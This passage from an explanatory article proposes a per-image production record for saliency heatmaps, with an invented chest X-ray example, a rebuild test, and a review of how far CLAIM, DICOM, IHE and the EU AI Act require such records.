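There is little sign so far that saliency cards have become a standard. Boggust and colleagues maintain a public repository with a template and cards for existing methods, and they invite others to contribute cards and fill gaps in the test results. Günther and colleagues call saliency cards closely related to their own proposal. But Lago and colleagues designed new cards without citing saliency cards, as did Gipiškis and Kurasova, and *OpenHEXAI* (2024) proposes another card, for studies of explanations with users. In published research, the idea of a card seems to have spread further than this format, though companies may use saliency cards internally without publishing them.

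### What a card leaves out

A saliency card describes a method, so it is the same for every picture made with that method. A radiologist could learn from the card for integrated gradients that black pixels score zero when the baseline is black, but not whether the vendor used a black baseline for the X-ray on the screen.

The problem is clearest for perceptual correspondence, because what people see depends on the rendering as well as the method. A colour map such as jet can mislead people whatever method produced the scores. Four of the five tests listed for this attribute would miss this, because they compare the highlighted area with one that people have marked. Only the fifth measures whether brightness matches the scores.

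A card also can't show whether a method worked well in a particular case. Günther and colleagues applied SHAP to predictions of heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age had a score of −0.22, which was fairly typical, since most patients of about that age had scores between −0.3 and −0.1. In another example, some similar patients of nearly the same age had positive scores and others had negative ones. In a third, the scores rose with age across similar patients, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers changed only the patient's age.

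The explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues document single explanations, so far only for tables of data. One card is for a person whose loan application a program has refused. It advises the applicant to raise their savings to 100 Deutschmarks, and adds that this may no longer work if they open a checking account or change jobs. Günther and colleagues want the provider to work out such limits, since the applicant cannot examine the model. They have not yet tested the cards with users.

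Each heatmap needs similar information about its own case. A radiologist who has read the method's card knows to ask about the baseline, the target and the colour scale, but only whoever made the heatmap can answer.

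## Documenting a single image

The maker of a heatmap can answer questions about its baseline, target and colour scale in advance by keeping a production record, which describes how the image was made.

### The fields of a production record

The fields in the table are a synthesis of research on these pictures and rules for medical imaging, not an official standard.

| Field | What to record | Mistake it prevents |
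|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and a fingerprint of the file of weights | Explaining one version of a model with a map from another |
| Input | The original image and every step that prepared it for the network, such as cropping and resizing | Thinking that the network ignored an area that it never received |
| Target and its value | The output explained, whether it is a score or a probability, its value, and the model's final answer | Taking a map for a rejected class as the reason for the model's answer |
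| Method | Name, software version, and the layer if the method uses one | Assuming that two maps labelled "saliency" measure the same thing |
| Baseline | The baseline image as a file, and the model's output for it | Thinking that an area did not matter when it could not receive a score |
| Steps, samples and seed | The number of steps or random samples, the rule for adding up the steps, and the random seed | Reading meaning into a detail that would vanish on a second run |
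| Raw scores | A file of the signed scores before any scaling or smoothing | Confusing evidence for the target with evidence against it |
| Rendering | Every step from scores to picture, in order, with its settings | Taking the width of a blur for the size of a region |
| Colour limits | The scores at both ends of the colour scale, whether other images share the scale, and the percentage of pixels clipped | Taking a bright colour for a strong effect |
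| Test results | Each test, the measure it used and the result, including failures | Trusting a neat map that does not depend on the model |
| Selection | How many pictures the maker produced, who chose this one, and by what rule | Taking the best example for a typical one |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight in the model file changes the code, so someone else can use it to confirm that they have the same file.

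Some of these fields have more support than others. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) asks authors to describe the model, the image preparation, the software versions and the settings of any explanation method. The experiments of Kindermans and colleagues are the main reason to store the baseline as an image, since "baseline: zero" can mean different images after different preprocessing. Sundararajan and Taly support keeping the raw signed scores, because taking absolute values hides the signs, and the colour limits, because scaling each map separately hides the size of the scores.

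Interviews by Boggust and colleagues support the field for samples and seeds. Kuturin and colleagues' detector shows why a map needs the model's output beside it. The rendering fields are based on work on colour and scaling by Vohra and colleagues and by Norrenbrock and colleagues. The selection field has the weakest support, because Borowski and colleagues found that hand-picking feature maps made little difference in their experiment.

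Scores saved separately from the coloured overlay are not necessarily raw. Idiap Research Institute's *Saliency Generation and Analysis (classification)* describes a program for medical images that sensibly saves the two in separate files, but the saved scores run from 0 to 1 and form an array the same size as the image. Someone who opens the file can't tell how large the scores were before scaling, whether any were negative, or how coarse the original grid was.

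If a person does part of the work by hand, the record should include their manual input as data. To locate the computer monitor in the video from each participant's eye-tracking glasses, Wang and Vallejo clicked on two corners of the screen in selected frames and saved the coordinates in a file. Anyone who repeated the work without that file would click on slightly different points and get a slightly shifted heatmap.

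A record for a feature visualisation needs the settings listed earlier for such images, including the starting image and the regularisers, but has no input photograph or baseline. The raw file is the final image before anyone adjusts its contrast or colours. It also helps to save a few intermediate images, which show where two runs began to differ. Each step depends on the one before, so tiny rounding differences between two computers can grow over thousands of steps.

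### An invented example

The record below is for an invented heatmap of a chest X-ray. The model, the patient and all the numbers are made up.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | LungCheck 4.2; fingerprint of weights 9f3c07a71e |
| Input | X-ray 20931, front view; reduced from 2,048 by 2,048 to 512 by 512 pixels by averaging blocks of 16; brightness scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white); no cropping |
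| Target and its value | Score for "fluid around the lungs": 2.1, a probability of 89%; model's answer: fluid present |
| Method | Integrated gradients, program version 1.8; no layer, because the method scores pixels |
| Baseline | Average of 500 X-rays without fluid, prepared in the same way; file "baseline-03"; score −1.4, a probability of 20% |
| Steps, samples and seed | 200 equal steps, trapezoidal rule; no random numbers, so no seed |
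| Raw scores | 512 by 512 signed scores; file "scores-0417" |
| Rendering, in order | 1. Blur the signed scores (Gaussian, standard deviation 6 pixels). 2. Clip them at the colour limits. 3. Colour them from blue (negative) through white (zero) to red (positive). 4. Enlarge the result to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels by bilinear interpolation. 5. Place it beside the X-ray with a colour bar |
| Colour limits | −0.0005 to 0.0005 for every X-ray; 0.2% of pixels clipped |
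| Test of this map | Sum of scores 3.4; expected sum 3.5 |
| Tests of the method | Average rank correlation of signed scores after randomising all weights: 0.01. Reddest point inside the fluid that radiologists had outlined: 61 of 100 X-rays |
| Selection | The program makes one map for every X-ray with a probability above 50%; nobody chose or discarded any |

With the baseline output in the record, anyone can run the completeness check on the scores:

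expected sum = 2.1 − (−1.4) = 3.5

gap = (3.5 − 3.4) / 3.5 = about 3%

This gap is within the 5% that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan usually achieved. If it were larger and stayed large after the maker added steps, the program would probably contain an error.

The record should store these values unrounded, because rounding can hide a failure. An output recorded as 2.1 could be anything from 2.05 to 2.15, and the other values are equally imprecise. The true gap could therefore be as large as 7%, or the scores could add up to slightly more than expected.

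A 3% gap in the total also doesn't mean that every pixel's score is within 3% of its correct value, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. And the check would not reveal that the program had loaded the wrong baseline if it used the same wrong image for both the scores and the baseline output.

"Sum of scores compared with change in output" is a better entry than "completeness: passed", because people use "completeness" for different things. In the Idiap Research Institute's program, the completeness test replaces important pixels with a local average and measures how the model's output changes. A map could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

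### The caption and the full record

A clinician needs only a small part of the record. For the invented X-ray, the caption could be:

> The model rated fluid around the lungs as likely on this X-ray (89%). Red areas raised its score and blue areas lowered it, compared with an average of X-rays without fluid. In tests, the reddest point lay outside the fluid in about four out of ten X-rays, so this map is not a reliable way to locate fluid or rule it out.

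The caption gives the target and its value, the meaning of the colours, the comparison and the main known weakness. The colour bar shows the scale. The caption omits the number of steps and the software version because they would not help the clinician interpret the map.

The full record is for anyone who has to establish what happened, such as an auditor investigating a missed diagnosis. The auditor can use it to check whether the hospital was using LungCheck 4.2 that day, whether the map belongs to this patient's X-ray, and whether the test results justify the warning in the caption. Each statement in the caption should therefore match an entry in the record. If the vendor retrains the model and the reddest point now misses the fluid in six out of ten X-rays, the caption and the record both have to change.

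A figure in a research paper needs a longer caption because readers may want to compare it with other figures. The caption should also name the method and the baseline, give the colour limits, and explain how the researchers chose the images.

### Choosing which images to show

A researcher who makes hundreds of heatmaps usually has space for only a few in a paper. Suppose a method produces a convincing map for 30 out of 100 photographs. If the researcher picks four maps at random, the chance that all four are convincing is less than 1%. A researcher who picks the four clearest will show only convincing maps, and readers will think the method works much better than it does.

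Researchers can try different settings on the same photograph. For example, three methods, four baselines and five blur widths give 60 versions of the map. If they publish the version that looks best, the record should mention the other 59.

The simplest way to avoid selective examples is to set the rule for choosing images before looking at the maps, for example "the first four images in a random order with seed 7". Hand-picked examples are fine for explaining how a method works if they are labelled as hand-picked in the caption, but they are poor evidence of how often it works.

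Tejani and colleagues suggest that authors consider showing some incorrectly classified cases, so that readers can understand an algorithm's strengths and limitations. Their advice is about the model's answers, but it is just as useful for heatmaps. If the maps for wrong answers look as sensible as those for right ones, readers will learn not to treat a sensible map as a sign that the answer is right.

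### The rebuild test

A good way to find out whether a record is complete is to ask a second person to rebuild the picture from it. This person should not have helped to make the picture, and should receive only the record and the files it names. The test has five steps:

1. Check the fingerprint of the weights, and confirm that the input and baseline files are the right ones.
2. Run the model on the input and the baseline, and compare the outputs with the recorded values.
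3. Compute the attribution scores and compare them with the stored raw scores.
4. Render the stored scores and compare the result with the stored picture.
5. List every setting that the record left open.

Rendering the stored scores rather than the newly computed ones shows where a problem lies. If the scores match but the pictures differ, the description of the rendering is wrong or incomplete. For example, it might leave out whether the maker blurred the scores before or after taking absolute values.

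Two computers may give slightly different results because they round numbers differently, so the maker should set a tolerance beforehand. With 256 colours in the invented example, each colour covers a range of about 0.000004. If every rebuilt score is within that distance of the stored one, no pixel will change by more than one colour, which nobody would notice. If the method uses random samples, the second person should use the recorded seed. If that seed doesn't give the same numbers on another computer, they can run the method several times and check whether the stored map falls within the usual variation.

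Rebuilding every map is unnecessary. A vendor could test one map for each new version of the software and then check a random sample of maps from daily use. If 5% of the records are faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

Some pictures can be only partly reproduced. Wang and Vallejo sent photographs to GPT-4o over the internet, so they could not fingerprint its weights, and the company that runs it can change or withdraw it. Someone else could still redraw their heatmaps from the model's saved answers. This would confirm the size of the discs, the blur and the scaling, but not that GPT-4o would give the same answers again.

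A successful rebuild shows only that the record is accurate, not that the map is faithful to the model.

### What existing rules require

CLAIM is a checklist of 44 items for research papers on AI in medical imaging. A panel of 72 people, including doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians, completed two rounds of surveys to revise it in 2024. Under item 31, authors who use an explanation method should describe it, "provide the parameters used to generate" the results, and "describe how these methods were validated in the current study".

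A strict reviewer might count the colour limits and the blur among the parameters, but the item does not mention them. A paper could name integrated gradients, its baseline and the number of steps without explaining what red means. Other items cover this kind of detail for the input images, including any rescaling, thresholds and changes to the brightness window. Requiring it for the resulting maps too would be a small change.

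The word "validated" is also ambiguous, which is why Tejani and colleagues discourage "validation" elsewhere in the checklist. Authors could satisfy item 31 with a test using random weights, a comparison with radiologists' outlines or a survey of doctors, but these establish different things.

Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which can store attribution scores as a parametric map. According to DICOM's *Parametric Map IOD* (2026), a parametric map holds a calculated value for each pixel, as a whole number or a decimal, so it can preserve small signed scores. DICOM's *Parametric Map Image Module* (2026) advises against lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail, because it would change the values.

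DICOM comes closest to covering rendering. A parametric map must include a window, the range of values that a display spreads from black to white, which works like a pair of colour limits. But colour is optional, and the program that displays the map may use a different colour table. The opacity of an overlay belongs in a separate object. The rules don't require the maker to record whether the scores were blurred or converted to absolute values before being stored.

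A heatmap can also enter a hospital's archive as a finished picture. DICOM's *Add codes for AI visual explanation maps* (2019), a proposal to extend the standard, allowed an explanation to be either a "screen shot" already laid over the scan or a parametric map that the receiving program overlays. Weasis' *AI DICOM Viewer*, the documentation of a free program for viewing scans, points out that users can't switch off or recompute a heatmap that is part of the picture. With a parametric map, the user chooses the colours, so two doctors may see the same scores in different colours. Storing both the scores and the finished picture is safest, because the scores let someone test the map and the picture shows what the maker intended doctors to see.

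The 2019 proposal also introduced three labels for the type of map: "class activation", "gradient-weighted class activation" (Grad-CAM) and "saliency". All three were adopted, and FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, lists their codes. The proposal defined "saliency" as the result of a single backward pass through the network. Integrated gradients needs many passes, so it fits none of the three definitions, although the proposal left the list open to additions.

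IHE, an organisation that helps hospital systems work together, specifies in *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) how these systems should use DICOM for the output of AI. The specification requires the label "saliency" for all saliency maps stored as parametric maps, so a gradient map and an integrated gradients map can carry the same label. Recording the settings that distinguish them is optional. DICOM's *Algorithm Identification* (2026), a report template, requires an algorithm's name and version but not its parameters. For other stored objects, DICOM's *Algorithm Identification Macro* (2024) similarly says that a text containing the parameters "can be included".

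IHE requires several things that belong in a production record. A finding with a saliency map must refer to both the map and the scan, and the display must be able to show the algorithm's name, version and manufacturer. But the display must also "allow the user to control blending parameters", and it may have to resize the map to fit the scan. The maker's record therefore can't fully describe what a doctor saw unless the display program also saves its settings. IHE's overview of the specification, *AI Results*, gives the specification's status as "trial implementation".

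One of IHE's invented examples shows how a record can expose a mistake. A program called PneumoScan CT examines a chest scan, reports that pneumonia is absent and supplies a saliency map. The report gives the program's version as 3.1.202008, but the information stored with the map gives 3.1.202006. The mismatch is probably a typing error, but in a real hospital it could mean that the map explains an older version of the model than the one that made the diagnosis. A doctor who saw only the map might also think that the program had found pneumonia.

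Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a more general duty. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough to "enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

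Article 13 does not mention heatmaps, baselines or colours, and a provider could meet the duty without supplying a heatmap. But a provider that relies on heatmaps to make the output understandable would struggle to argue that deployers can interpret them without knowing what the colours mean.

### Effort, secrecy and unread records

Software can write most of the full record for an image. The model, method, baseline, rendering steps and colour limits stay the same until someone changes the program, so the maker can describe them once for each version. Each new map then adds only its input, target value, sum of scores and a few other entries. At four bytes per score, the raw scores for the invented X-ray take about one megabyte, so 100,000 such maps would need about 100 gigabytes. QIICR's *Parametric maps* describes command-line programs that convert the results of image analysis into DICOM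 parametric maps, a standard format for storing scores.

The tests take more time because someone has to design them and collect suitable images. A researcher who makes a quick heatmap to look for bugs doesn't need to do all this. The effort is easier to justify when other people will rely on the picture, particularly if they can't ask its maker about it.

Companies may reasonably object that some fields of a record would reveal trade secrets. For a simple model such as 3x₁ − 2x₂, the raw gradient scores are the model's weights. Scores from a real network reveal far less, but someone who collected enough of them might learn something about how the network works. Sokol and Flach also warn that explanations can leak information about the training data. A company can therefore share the weights and raw scores only with an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. It can publish the fingerprint,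 because nobody can work out the weights from it.

Secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving out the target, the sign convention or the colour limits. These settings reveal almost nothing about how a company built its model, and readers can't interpret the image without them.

The most serious objection is that nobody will read the records, so nobody will notice when they are wrong. Experience with the CLAIM checklist supports this. *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, a summary from the European Society of Radiology, covers a review of 118 papers that cited CLAIM. Only 12 included a completed checklist, while 70 mentioned following it without providing any proof. When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

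Authors filled in those checklists about their own papers. Values that a program saves while it makes a map should contain fewer careless errors, although a faulty program can save wrong values every time. Most records also don't need a regular reader, because they are mainly used to settle a question after something has gone wrong. Rebuilding a random sample of maps would show whether the records are good enough for that.

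Software can check some entries before anyone sees the map. For example, it could withhold a map if the sum of its scores differs from the expected value by more than 5%, or if the map and the diagnosis come from different versions of the model.
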